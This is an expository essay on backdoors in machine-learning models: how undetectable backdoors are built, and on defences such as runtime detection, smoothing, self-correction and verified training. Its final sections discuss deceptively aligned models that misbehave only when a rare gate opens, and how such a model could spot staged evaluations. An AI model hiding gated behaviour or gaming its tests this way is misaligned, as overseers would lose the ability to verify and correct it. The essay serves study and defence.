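In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa point out that in the 2024 construction even the honestly generated models must contain neural-network versions of obfuscated circuits. They add that cryptographers believe obfuscation is possible under well-founded assumptions, but that these constructions remain far from practical. An evaluator could also adopt the blunt rule of rejecting every obfuscated network, whether or not it has a backdoor. The undetectability guarantee does not protect Snoogle from that rule, because it covers only comparisons between obfuscated models.

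### A backdoor that unlimited computation cannot reliably detect

An evaluator with unlimited time could try every possible key on the cosine network and look for the layers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a different kind of backdoor, in deep networks that meet three constraints. The backdoored and honest models are so close statistically that no test can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs.

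- The first layer multiplies the *n* input numbers by an *m*-by-*n* matrix of random normal weights, with *m* much smaller than *n*. Training never changes this matrix. Layers like this are a known way to compress data, since they roughly preserve the distances between inputs.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that a small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one. Training is otherwise free to set them.
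- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor sits in the matrix, and a single row is enough to see the idea. Take the weights 0.7, 1.2, −0.3 and 0.2. With the signs +, −, −, + they cancel: 0.7 − 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0. A long row of random weights almost always has some pattern of signs that nearly cancels it, but finding a very good one is hard, much like sorting a heap of stones into two piles of almost exactly equal weight. Snoogle avoids the search by picking the signs first. It tosses *n* coins to get a pattern *z* of +1s and −1s, then draws each row at random subject to the condition that *z* nearly cancels it. Writing *A* for the matrix, this makes *Az* almost zero. For any input *x*,

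*A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az* ≈ *Ax*,

and since the later layers cannot magnify a tiny difference very much, the network gives nearly the same output for *x* + *z* as for *x*.

Honest matrices contain such patterns too. There are 2^*n* patterns of signs, and a typical random matrix has some that qualify as long as Snoogle's limit on the size of the row totals is at least about √*n* × 2^(−*n*/*m*). Compared with honest sampling, Snoogle's procedure scales the probability of each matrix in proportion to its number of qualifying patterns. Much of the proof shows that this number varies little between random matrices, so the procedure barely changes the distribution. Snoogle's advantage is that it knows one of the patterns in a matrix that an honest trainer could well have drawn.

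Closeness here means total variation distance, the largest gap any test can achieve in the guessing game with unlimited running time. Theorem 7 bounds it by about √(*m*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors. This bound goes to zero as *n* grows relative to *m*, but it is not negligible in the cryptographer's sense. Bogdanov and colleagues show in their Theorem 4 that an efficient test achieves a gap of about that size. The test sums the squares of all the weights in the matrix. Forcing each row to cancel along one direction shortens the row slightly, so the total is slightly low.

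Suppose the input has a million numbers and the first layer has a thousand neurons. The matrix then has a billion weights, and in an honest model their squares sum to a billion on average, with a standard deviation of about 45,000. The backdoor lowers the average by about 1,000. A tester who uses this in the guessing game wins about 50.4% of the time. Unlike a negligible edge, this one adds up across models. If Snoogle had independently backdoored about 18,000 such models, the combined shortfall would be three standard deviations, and an auditor who had all of them would have good grounds for suspicion.

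### What the key is worth

Theorem 7 also bounds how much power the key gives its owner, which Bogdanov and colleagues call the strength of the backdoor and define as the ratio δ₁/δ₀. δ₀ is the largest difference in output that the owner ever gets between *x* and *x* + *z*. No efficient outsider, even with all the weights, can find two distinct inputs whose outputs are less than δ₁ apart, except with negligible probability. If the ratio is 1 or less, the definition doesn't guarantee that the owner can do anything outsiders can't.

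The paper proves its bound for networks that use the leaky ReLU, a neuron that passes positive numbers through unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope α. If there are *d* layers, and each trained layer stretches some directions at most γ times as much as others, the strength is at least of the order of

α^*d* × 2^(*n*/*m*) / (√*n* × *m*^(1/2+ε) × γ^(*d*−1))

for any fixed ε > 0. The factor that matters most is 2^(*n*/*m*), which is exponential in how far the first layer compresses its input.

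Corollary 3 uses the example values *m* = *n*^(1/2), *d* = *n*^(1/4), a slope of at least 1/100, and γ of up to 2^(*n*^(1/5)). The strength is then exponential in *m*. For the million inputs above, the first layer has a thousand neurons, there are about 32 layers, and the trained layers may stretch one direction up to about 59,000 times as much as another. The factor 2^(*n*/*m*) is 2^1000, or about 10^301. Even if every other quantity is at its least favourable value, the formula still gives more than 10^80, ignoring a constant that the theorem does not specify.

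With a thousand rows of a million weights, a random pattern of signs gives row totals of around 1,000. The best known efficient algorithm reduces them to the order of 30, and Snoogle's pattern reduces them to roughly 10^−298. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can get every total below 1/*m*^ε, even if it may use other small whole numbers in place of the signs. This assumption again follows from the hardness of worst-case lattice problems.

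The paper's experiments are at a much smaller scale. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network with 784 inputs and 256 neurons in the first layer on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothes. The network turned each picture into a list of numbers from which a simple classifier could name the garment with about 89% accuracy, against at most 84% for linear models. The backdoor worked. An ankle boot with the scaled-up pattern added to it landed much closer to the original boot than another picture of a boot did. But at this size 2^(*n*/*m*) is only about 8, and the formula, taken without its constant, gives a strength far below 1, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's guarantee.

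A separate test on single matrices with 100 columns made the cancellation far more exact than the theorem allows. With 30 rows, the planted pattern gave an output of length 3.3 × 10^−10, while the best of three search methods found a pattern with an output of length 0.13. An honest matrix of that size would almost never have a pattern as good as the planted one, so an evaluator with unlimited time could prove the tampering by checking all 2^100 patterns. The paper acknowledges that such models are no longer statistically close to honest ones and leaves open whether an efficient test could tell them apart. If the cancellation is too exact, a standard lattice algorithm (LLL) can recover the pattern.

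With such a key, the owner can find distant inputs that give nearly equal outputs. Unlike Snoogle with its loan customers, the owner cannot choose an output or change the one that *x* receives, so the key is not a switch to bad behaviour. The harm comes where a system should distinguish two inputs and doesn't, for example when it compares the outputs for two pictures to decide whether they match. The theorem does not cover the bank's classifier. A network that answers only approve or refuse gives many applications the same output, so anybody can find two that collide, and the second constraint fails. The experiment therefore used a network that outputs a list of numbers.

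No one could hide every kind of switch this well. Suppose backdoored models almost always have an input that triggers some harmful behaviour, and honestly trained models almost never do. A tester with unlimited time could then tell the two apart by searching every input. This kind of switch can therefore be hidden only from testers with limited time, as in the obfuscation argument.

The cosine backdoor from 2022 does change the answer, but its strength is less than one, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, who credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with the observation. This means that an efficient outsider without the key can outperform the owner. They give no proof, but the formula for the network makes the claim believable. Changing a single input number by 1 shifts the quantity inside each cosine by a normally distributed amount, typically about one full cycle. That scrambles the cosines,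 so the sign of their total should be close to a coin toss. An outsider who tries a few such changes will probably find one that flips the answer, whereas the key alters many input numbers by about 2 each. The key is still useful because its owner can flip the answer on any input without access to the network. But an honestly trained network of this type is fragile in much the same way, so the bank would gain less than it might expect from knowing that its network was clean.

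### Clean compared with what

"Indistinguishable from a clean model" is precise only once the clean models are specified. In the guessing game of Goldwasser and colleagues, the clean model comes from Train, which each white-box theorem defines differently. For the cosine networks, Train is the random Fourier features method with honest random numbers. For the 2024 construction, it is a procedure that ends by obfuscating the model, and for the 2026 construction, it leaves the random first layer unchanged. If the bank had ordered an ordinary network with every layer trained, it could distinguish any of these models from what it ordered without contradicting the theorems.

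Goldwasser and her three colleagues had used the same point to distinguish their result from an earlier one. In 2021 Ankur Moitra, Elchanan Mossel and Colin Sandon showed how to build a model that fits its training data, mislabels everything else, and still cannot be distinguished from one that generalises well. That model is an obfuscated program, and Goldwasser and colleagues object that no natural training algorithm would return one.

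Choosing the comparison is hardest for an ordinary pre-trained classifier, such as one downloaded from a public repository. Training has produced one set of weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues create a distribution by adding a calibrated amount of random normal noise to some of the finished weights. If the classifier separates its classes decisively enough, the noisy versions all give the same labels as the original, so the researchers count them as clean. The backdoored model contains the same noise plus a faint signal along a secret direction. The researchers prove that telling the backdoored model from the noisy reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves few coordinates.

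Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that this reference is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights. Developers don't normally finish training a classifier by adding calibrated noise to it, and the proof does not rule out a test that distinguishes noisy weights from ordinary ones. Choudhary and colleagues' answer is that a sound detector should not reject any classifier that does its job and contains no planted trigger, including a noisy one. How persuasive this is depends on how often harmless suppliers add such noise. A detector that reacts to noise will raise many false alarms if they do it regularly. If they almost never do, a repository could refuse noisy models while turning away few harmless ones, and the attacker could no longer pass off a backdoored model as a harmless noisy one, as the proof requires.

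Eggen and colleagues do not solve the problem for their own backdoor either. They plant it by transforming the weights of a trained model, and they assume the detector has access to neither the clean model nor its distribution. Detection then becomes a test between two unknown distributions, which they conjecture is intractable in practice.

An evaluator who can get the original file can do more than either setting assumes. Subtracting the original weights from the delivered ones shows exactly which weights the supplier changed and by how much. That would not settle whether the changes hide a backdoor, since the noise in a harmless copy would also appear as changed weights, but the evaluator could use the original instead.

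## Catching or removing a trigger without knowing what it is

The impossibility results so far concern judging the whole model before anyone uses it. The bank could instead check whether each application is a trigger as it arrives, which researchers call runtime detection. Or it could process every application in a way that would disarm any trigger, without determining whether one is present. The theorems don't rule out either approach. An attacker has to submit the trigger to use it, so the bank doesn't have to search for it among all possible inputs, as a tester examining the model in advance would.

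### Judging one input when it arrives

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes STRIP, an influential runtime method that Gao and colleagues published in 2019. STRIP mixes an incoming picture with various perturbations and measures how much the predicted labels vary. If the picture carries a conventional trigger, such as a patch of pixels, the backdoor keeps forcing the same label, so too little variation suggests a trigger. The method slows the model down, raises false alarms on unusual but harmless pictures, and may fail against an attacker who designs a trigger with the method in mind. The signature trigger would defeat it, because mixing destroys the signature and the labels then vary as they would for a picture without a trigger. Detectors that examine the weights can be just as fragile. A statistic in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune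 Weights* (2026) identified the exact trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary planted backdoors, but an attacker who adds the statistic to the training objective defeats it without any trade-off.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a game to find out what a defence can achieve against an attacker who knows how it works. The attacker and defender both know a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

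1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger *t*.
3. The attacker, who now knows *t*, chooses a backdoored function *g* from the same class. It must answer differently from *f* on *t*, and it may disagree with *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random input or *g* with *t*. The defender then accepts or rejects.

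The defender has white-box access to the function and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. In the bank example, Snoogle starts with a classifier that has no backdoor, a random customer applies, and Snoogle alters the classifier so that it misclassifies that application and almost no others.

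The defender has a chance only because of the random draw in step 2. Suppose instead that the attacker picks the trigger as well as both classifiers, and that each classifier in the class approves exactly one application. The attacker picks a random application A as the trigger and declares that the original classifier approves only A. It then delivers a classifier that approves only B, another random application. The two classifiers disagree only on A and B, which make up 2/2^*n* of all *n*-bit inputs. The defender receives a classifier that approves one random application, along with a different random application that it refuses. The defender would see the same thing if the coin had selected the original classifier and a fresh input, so even a defender with unlimited time can only guess.

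Here the attacker has removed an odd approval from *f* and called the result backdoored. No one can tell from the two functions alone which is the original. The rules of the game prevent this by making the attacker commit to *f* before the draw.

### Relearning the function and voting

With unlimited time, a defender's success depends almost entirely on how flexible the class of functions is, as measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, meaning that its functions can label those inputs in every possible way. For example, the class of classifiers that approve applicants with incomes above some threshold and refuse the rest has a VC dimension of 1. These classifiers can approve or refuse any single applicant, but none of them approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. ARC notes that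 the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

Theorem 4.1 in the paper says that if the VC dimension is *d*, the best confidence an unlimited defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ hides constant factors. Confidence therefore tends to 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/*d*. The proof supplies constants: some method always wins with probability at least 1 − 15*d*ε, and some attacker always holds the defender to 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2, or to 1/2 if that is larger. With *d* = 1,000, a backdoor that changes one answer in a million leaves the defender at least 98.5% confidence, while one that changes one answer in a thousand can reduce the defender to guessing.

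The winning method predicts *f*'s output on the given input and rejects the input if the delivered function's output differs. The defender doesn't have *f*, but the delivered function agrees with it almost everywhere, so the defender can learn an approximation to *f* from the delivered function's outputs on random inputs. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's 1994 algorithm takes *m* − 1 labelled examples and predicts the label of a new random input with an error probability of at most *d*/*m*.

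More examples improve the prediction but also raise the chance that the sample contains an input on which *f* and *g* disagree, which could make the prediction wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore keep each sample small, with *m* about 1/(5ε), then repeat the procedure with fresh samples and take a majority vote.

Suppose *d* = 10 and ε is one in 100,000. Each run uses 20,000 examples, so the probability that the sample includes an input on which the two functions differ is at most 20,000/100,000, or 20%. If the sample contains no such inputs, the prediction is wrong with probability at most about 1 in 2,000. If the defender does 2,000 runs, the majority can be wrong only if at least a quarter of the runs had a sample containing such an input or at least a quarter mispredicted for some other reason.

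Spoiled samples occur independently, so the probability that a 20% rate produces 25% or more over 2,000 runs is below e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. Mispredictions need a cruder bound, because the learner may tend to mispredict the same input in every run. Their average rate is at most 1 in 2,000, so the rate can reach 25% in at most 0.2% of cases. If the defender instead receives the honest function, it wrongly rejects with probability at most 0.1%. Overall, the defender wins more than 99.8% of games.

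The bound on mispredictions depends on the trigger being random. *d*/*m* is an average over inputs, and it applies to *t* only because the game draws *t* from the same distribution before the attacker chooses *g*. An attacker who could choose *t* would look for an input that the learner gets wrong every time, and voting would not correct the error.

The attacker's strategy in the theorem uses a shattered set, meaning a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker gives each input in the set a probability of ε, except for one harmless default, which gets the remaining probability. If the randomly drawn trigger is any input other than the default, the attacker flips the label of that input alone. The labels of the other inputs therefore give no information about what the trigger's label should be.

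The method is too slow to be practical. The small example above needs 40 million evaluations of the model to judge one input, and the 1994 algorithm takes exponential time. However, any efficient learner can replace that algorithm. A class is efficiently PAC learnable (for "probably approximately correct") if an efficient algorithm can use random labelled examples to produce, with high probability, a function with a low error rate. Christiano and colleagues prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable.

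They also give a method that needs no voting. The defender samples one function at random from the neighbourhood of the delivered one, with a probability that falls exponentially as the two disagree on more inputs, and compares the two functions' answers on the input in question. This loses only a logarithmic factor. They hope developers could approximate it by adding random noise to the model's weights instead of learning a new model from scratch.

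Defence can also be possible when efficient learning is not. One example is a class of 2^*n* functions whose outputs are independent coin tosses. No efficient algorithm can learn one of these functions from examples, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no *g* close enough to *f* and the defender wins by always accepting. The formal proof assumes that every program has access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary pseudorandom function would also work.

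### Obfuscation beats an efficient defender

Now suppose the class contains all polynomial-size circuits, which can compute essentially anything that a neural network can. Its VC dimension is polynomial in *n*, so if the attacker changes the function's output on only one of the 2^*n* inputs, a defender with unlimited computing power wins almost every time. But Theorem 5.5 (5.2 in ARC's blog post) shows that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender does at most negligibly better than guessing.

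The attack uses a pseudorandom function, which combines a secret key *K* with an input and returns a bit. Without the key, nobody can efficiently tell its outputs from coin tosses. Some of these functions are puncturable, which means *K* can be used to make a punctured key that gives the right output on every input except one, *t*, and doesn't help anyone guess the output on *t*.

The attacker makes all inputs equally likely and chooses as *f* an obfuscated copy of the pseudorandom function with a random key *K*. After seeing *t*, the attacker writes a program that returns a stored bit on *t*, the opposite of the correct answer, and uses the punctured key on all other inputs. The attacker then obfuscates this program to get *g*. The proof that the defender cannot recognise *g* and *t* uses a third program, which is the same as *g* except that the stored bit is correct.

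1. The defender who holds *f* and a fresh random input is in the same position as one who holds *f* and *t*, because *t* is random too and *f* does not depend on it.
2. The third program gives the same answers as *f* on every input, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable, even to someone who knows *t*.
3. The third program and *g* differ only in the stored bit. Anyone who could tell them apart could use the punctured key to tell the correct answer on *t* from the opposite one, and puncturing rules that out.

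Together these steps show that no efficient defender can distinguish *f* with a random input from *g* with its trigger. This goes further than the obfuscated backdoors that a tester cannot find by reading the model, because here the defender is given the trigger, is told that it might be one, and still cannot tell whether it is.

The original function in this proof is strange because its answer on one input has no connection with its answers on others. A loan classifier, by contrast, should mostly give similar answers to people with similar finances. The theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits, but one might still exist for more restricted classes. Christiano and colleagues ask whether there is one for circuits of logarithmic depth, which nobody can learn efficiently if a standard cryptographic assumption holds.

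### Checking how a decision tree reached its answer

Decision trees can be defended with no more computation than running the model once. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit to check next, until the input reaches a leaf that holds the final answer. If the path to a leaf checks *k* different bits and all inputs are equally likely, a share 2^−*k* of inputs reaches that leaf. Theorem 6.1 covers trees with at most *s* leaves, where *s* is polynomial in *n*. The defender finds the leaf that the input reaches and rejects the input if that leaf's share is δ/*s* or less.

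With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the cut-off is one input in 100,000, so the defender rejects any input that needs 17 or more questions. An honest tree causes false alarms on at most 1% of inputs, because it has at most 1,000 leaves below the cut-off and each receives at most one input in 100,000.

Suppose the tree is backdoored. Since the trigger is random, the original tree would have sent it to a leaf above the cut-off with 99% probability. The two trees give opposite answers on the trigger, and so also on every input that shares its leaf in both trees. The share of such inputs is at least the product of the two leaves' shares, and the attacker must keep it to at most ε. If ε is below one in 10 billion and the original leaf's share is above one in 100,000, then the backdoored leaf's share must be below one in 100,000, so the defender rejects.

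Intuitively, a small decision tree can single out one input only by applying a long series of tests to it, and the defender can count those tests. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic, because the defender looks at how the model computed its answer and never runs the model on any other input.

They also show why the idea does not extend easily. A natural version for Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND and OR gates, would flag an input if some gate receives a combination of values that it almost never receives on random inputs. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original formula outputs 1 if the last two of the *n* bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, so the two disagree on a single input. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula would contain one large AND that almost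 never outputs 1, which would reveal the backdoor. Read nested the same logic so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination at least an eighth of the time. A defender might have to rewrite the formula into a plainer form before checking it, and nobody has a general method for that.

### Averaging away a small trigger

The remaining runtime defences don't try to recognise triggers. They replace the model's answer with one that a trigger should not be able to affect. In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of the input, adds random normal noise to every number in each copy, and takes the model's most common answer. Vafa teaches the theorem behind it, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019. If a share *p* of noisy copies gets the winning answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, then the smoothed model gives that same answer for every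 input within a distance

*R* = σ × Φ^−1(*p*),

where Φ^−1(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose Snoogle hides a 128-bit signature and the answer bit in the least significant bits of 129 pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel changes by at most 1/255, so the trigger moves the picture by at most √129/255, or about 0.045. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1 and 70% of the noisy copies of the original picture agree, *R* is about 0.052, which is larger. The triggered picture therefore gets the same smoothed answer as the original.

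The guarantee holds only for triggers smaller than *R*. Raising σ increases *R* at first, but it also blurs the input. The votes then split more evenly, *p* falls towards 1/2, and both *R* and the accuracy drop. The cosine network from the previous section is a hard case. A key that adds about 2 to each of a hundred input numbers moves the input by 20, and noise large enough to cover that distance would scramble the cosines and leave the vote almost evenly split.

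An attacker can also corrupt the classifier's answers for a whole neighbourhood of inputs. Suppose Snoogle wants one particular application approved and makes the classifier approve everything close to it. The neighbourhood is such a small share of all inputs that the bank's accuracy figure barely changes. But nearly all the noisy copies of the application fall inside it, so the large majority are approved and smoothing returns the wrong answer.

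### Correcting an answer with random related questions

Snoogle can corrupt any small region without the bank noticing, but it cannot corrupt a large share of all inputs, because the bank would see the mistakes in its accuracy test. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) builds a defence on this fact. The defence queries the model on inputs that may lie far from the one in question, each of which looks like an ordinary random input when taken by itself, and works out the answer from the replies. The paper compares this with hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The analogy came from Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors.

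The idea goes back to work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Imagine a calculator that adds numbers modulo 100 and gets 15% of sums wrong, and a user who wants 27 + 58. The user picks a random number, say 81, and uses the calculator to work out 27 + 81 = 8, then 58 − 81 = 77, and finally 8 + 77 = 85. If the errors fall at random, all three answers are right about 61% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certainly correct.

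The calculator trick is too weak against a deliberate attacker, who could corrupt every pair of numbers that adds up to 85. These are only 1% of all pairs, but the last of the three questions is always one of them. For the trick to be safe, each question has to be equally likely to be any possible input, whatever input the user started from.

For polynomials, a classical method that Vafa presents achieves this. Say the right answers follow a polynomial of degree 2 in two variables, *xy* + 1, in arithmetic modulo 101. The bank wants the answer at the point (2, 3) and suspects that the model is wrong there. It picks a random direction, for instance (1, 4), and takes one, two and three steps from the point, which leads to (3, 7), (4, 11) and (5, 15). The model answers 22, 45 and 76. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree 2 is a quadratic in the number of steps, and three values determine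 a quadratic. Its value at step zero is

3 × 22 − 3 × 45 + 76 = 7,

which is the right answer, 2 × 3 + 1. The bank has obtained it without knowing the polynomial and without asking the model about (2, 3).

Because the direction is random, each of the three points is equally likely to be any input. If the model is wrong on at most one input in nine, all three replies are right at least two-thirds of the time, so repeating the process with new random directions and taking the most common answer makes an error unlikely. For a polynomial of degree *d* in *n* variables, this takes *d* + 1 questions per round regardless of *n*, whereas learning the polynomial from scratch means finding roughly *n*^*d* coefficients.

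Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to ordinary real numbers, where it is much more demanding. If the inputs come from a bounded region, taking a fixed number of steps along a line may lead outside it. They therefore sample points that all lie on one line through the input, with each point on its own uniformly distributed over the region. In high dimensions these points are usually far from the input, so the bank has to extrapolate a long way, which magnifies small errors. For a linear task with *n* input numbers, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20*n*) on most inputs for the corrected answer to be within δ on every input. For a polynomial of degree *d*, the error can grow by a factor of the order of (*nd*²)^*d*, which is about 7 × 10^11 with 1,000 input numbers and degree 3. In a closely related setting, they prove that the factor must grow at least as fast as *n*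 raised to a power proportional to *d*.

The attacker can still push the answer up or down within the final margin of error. For linear tasks with harmless noise in the data, a refined version uses some trusted labelled examples to remove this bias, so the attacker can influence only how widely the answers scatter.

Another of their methods produces an entire clean model. Any function of *n* bits is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether an even or odd number of the bits in some subset are set. If every parity in the true function has a large enough weight, the Goldreich-Levin algorithm can list all of those parities by querying the suspect model. The attacker cannot change the list without making the model noticeably less accurate. The bank then discards the suspect model and estimates each weight from trusted data. Decision trees with at most log *n* questions on any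 path meet the condition on weights. The standard way to learn such trees from random examples takes on the order of *n*^(log *n*) steps, or about 10^30 for *n* = 1,000.

However, the theorem applies only if the untrusted model is very accurate. For those trees and *n* = 1,000, the model's error rate must be below about 3 in 100 million. By the rule of three, the bank would need to see no mistakes on about 100 million trusted examples to confirm this.

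Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a successful defence without referring to a backdoor, since none has been detected. Many different models reach any given accuracy, and they treat a backdoor as an attacker's malicious choice among them. A defence is secure if its output is essentially the same whichever of these models the attacker supplies, and matches the "canonical model" that a clean procedure chosen by the defender would produce. The canonical model may be wrong on some inputs, but the attacker can't influence which ones.

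This approach lets the attacker choose the input but requires the task to be benign. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chooses the task, and the game is winnable because the input is random. The bank can check the model's accuracy, but it generally has to assume that the right answers follow a linear function, a low-degree polynomial or another suitable pattern. If the correct labels were random, querying the model would give the bank no advantage over collecting the same number of labels itself. Vafa's lecture lists as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind.

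### Proving that training ran as specified

A client could also try to prevent backdoors by asking Snoogle for a SNARK, which is a short proof that a computation ran as specified. Anyone can check the proof much faster than they could repeat the computation. Some SNARKs reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so Snoogle could prove that it trained the classifier honestly without disclosing its training data.

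The claim must also cover the random numbers, because the cosine backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues required tampering only with them. In the scheme Vafa describes, an honest party supplies these numbers. If the bank has private data, it can instead train the model jointly with Snoogle using secure two-party computation, which prevents Snoogle from departing from the procedure or learning anything about the bank's data.

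Neither technique checks the training data for malicious examples. Snoogle could add examples that teach the classifier to approve any application with a certain odd feature, then truthfully prove that it trained on that data as specified. Vafa says cryptography alone cannot prevent this and points to work on making training robust to bad examples. He also notes that these proofs still need a great deal of engineering before they are practical for models as large as today's.

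Verified training is meant to guard against a dishonest supplier. If the specified procedure unintentionally produces a change in the model's values that appears only when a trigger is present, the proof will be valid and the model will still have the change.

### When the trigger is not random

ARC studies the game mainly as a model of that emergent case, with a fully cooperative model as *f* and the deceptively aligned one as *g*. At first, Theorem 4.1 seems encouraging. If the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and the deceptive model misbehaved on a share of inputs that was large compared with 1/*d*, training would encounter the misbehaviour often enough to remove it. A deception that survives training should therefore have a small ε, which is the case where the defender can win.

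The defender wins by drawing samples that are likely to miss a random trigger, but a deceptively aligned model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about whether it is being trained. Relearning may also reproduce the problem, since the worry is that ordinary learning led to deception. In the worked example, all 2,000 relearned models might misbehave on the same input, and the defender would accept that input because the models agreed. ARC concludes that the strategy probably relies on this flaw in the analogy between backdoors and deceptive alignment. It has similar doubts about other methods that favour more "normal" functions, because deceptive reasoning may be general enough for those methods to favour it too.

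Mechanistic defences might transfer better. If a detector could find the part of a model that detects that training is over, it could raise an alarm whenever that part became active, however the trigger had been chosen. But so far the decision tree is almost the only example with a proof. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes related work at ARC that uses a model's internals to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by sampling. Its example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The experiments it reports used language models with only one to four layers.

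Unlike the defender in the game, the developer of a model also has a record of how the model was made. In the obfuscation proof, the attacker starts with the full key *K* and delivers only the punctured one. A defender who had *K* could compute the correct answer on any input, compare it with the delivered function's answer, and catch the trigger immediately. A developer can keep the training data and every intermediate version of a model, and ARC suggests that this might be enough to detect a trigger even if the finished model is too obscure to understand. This is a conjecture, and no theorem yet establishes how much of the record a defender would need. The bank would not have the record, because it receives only the finished classifier from Snoogle.

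ARC proposes several changes to the game to bring it closer to the case ARC cares about. One would require the attacker to learn *f* from a dataset. Another would let the attacker choose the trigger, as long as it meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. A third would limit the attacker's computing budget, and a fourth would show the defender every step of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching a model train.

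## What the theorems imply for value changes that appear only in rare conditions

The new versions of the game that ARC proposes all concern a defender who judges one input at a time. A developer also has to decide in advance whether to release a successor model, usually on the evidence of many answers that match its predecessor's. The signature results suggest a pessimistic argument about that evidence, with four premises:

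- The successor may hold a gated value change.
- The evaluators cannot open the gate, because they cannot produce an input that meets the condition.
- After the release, users or events will produce such an input.
- The evaluators can only submit inputs and read outputs.

If all this is true, no efficient behavioural test can rule the change out.

The conclusion follows if "cannot" is meant in the cryptographic sense, that every efficient procedure for finding such an input fails except with negligible probability. The successor then gives the same test answers with or without the gate, so a clean record is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's estimate. An evaluator who put the probability of such a change at 1% before the test should still put it at 1% after a million clean answers. By contrast, if one random input in a million opened the gate, a successor with the change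 would pass that test only about 37% of the time, and a clean result would lower the estimate from 1% to about 0.4%.

The premise that a successor may hold such a change is easy to grant, because it claims only a possibility. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from their black-box theorem that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. The theorem does not estimate how often trainers plant backdoors, or address whether training produces such changes unintentionally. The premises about who can open the gate are stronger claims, and whether they hold depends on the kind of gate.

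### Three kinds of gate

| Kind of gate | Example | Cost to the tester | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but samplable | A medical question in a dialect that few users write | About 3/*p* test inputs if a share *p* of inputs opens it; far fewer after a good guess | Any user, by accident |
| Recognisable but hard to stage | A real handover of authority; a real date after the release | Low for a crude imitation; high, or dangerous, for a convincing one | Whoever really hands over the authority; for a date, nobody needs to act |
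| Cryptographically locked | A valid digital signature; the factors of a 600-digit number | Beyond any efficient tester | The key holder; everyone, if somebody publishes the solution; otherwise nobody |

Evaluators can find a samplable gate by testing enough inputs. If one request in 100,000 opens it, they need about 300,000 test inputs, drawn from the same mixture as real requests, for a 95% chance of opening it at least once (the rule of three).

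Conditions that are hard to stage are harder to test. Anyone can write a prompt claiming that the year is 2032 or that the model now controls a company's payments, but it is difficult to get the model to respond as it would if the claim were true. This reverses the roles in the guessing game, since the evaluators now produce the imitation and the model is the distinguisher. But the imitation doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the successor misbehaves whenever it classifies a situation as real, and it misclassifies 1% of staged scenes. Then 300 independent scenes have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it misclassifies one scene in 10,000, the evaluators need 30,000 scenes for the same chance.

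That calculation depends heavily on independence. If every staged scene has the same telltale flaw, such as an email system in which nobody ever makes a typing error, the model may recognise them all as staged, and more scenes of the same sort won't help. *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is much more pessimistic than the 1% example. It argues that any small imperfection in the test scenes gives a deceptive model something to exploit. Penalising the misbehaviour that tests expose may also just move it to situations that the tests don't cover. The post therefore describes black-box approaches as "kind of hopeless".

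That seems too strong, because the argument shows that a model could rely on a telltale flaw, but not how often it would. The point about penalties is harder to answer. If developers train on their staged scenes and then test on similar ones, a clean result may mean only that the model has learned to recognise the scenes. They would do better to build some scenes differently and keep them out of training.

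Evaluators cannot convincingly simulate some conditions without actually creating them. A convincing handover of authority might include payments that clear, staff who carry out instructions, and weeks of consistent news from outside, and evaluators who arranged all of this would have handed over real authority. Developers need AI systems to reject catastrophically dangerous options but cannot safely test this directly, a general problem that *Giving AIs safe motivations* describes as "generalization without room for mistakes." More computing power would not make such a test safer.

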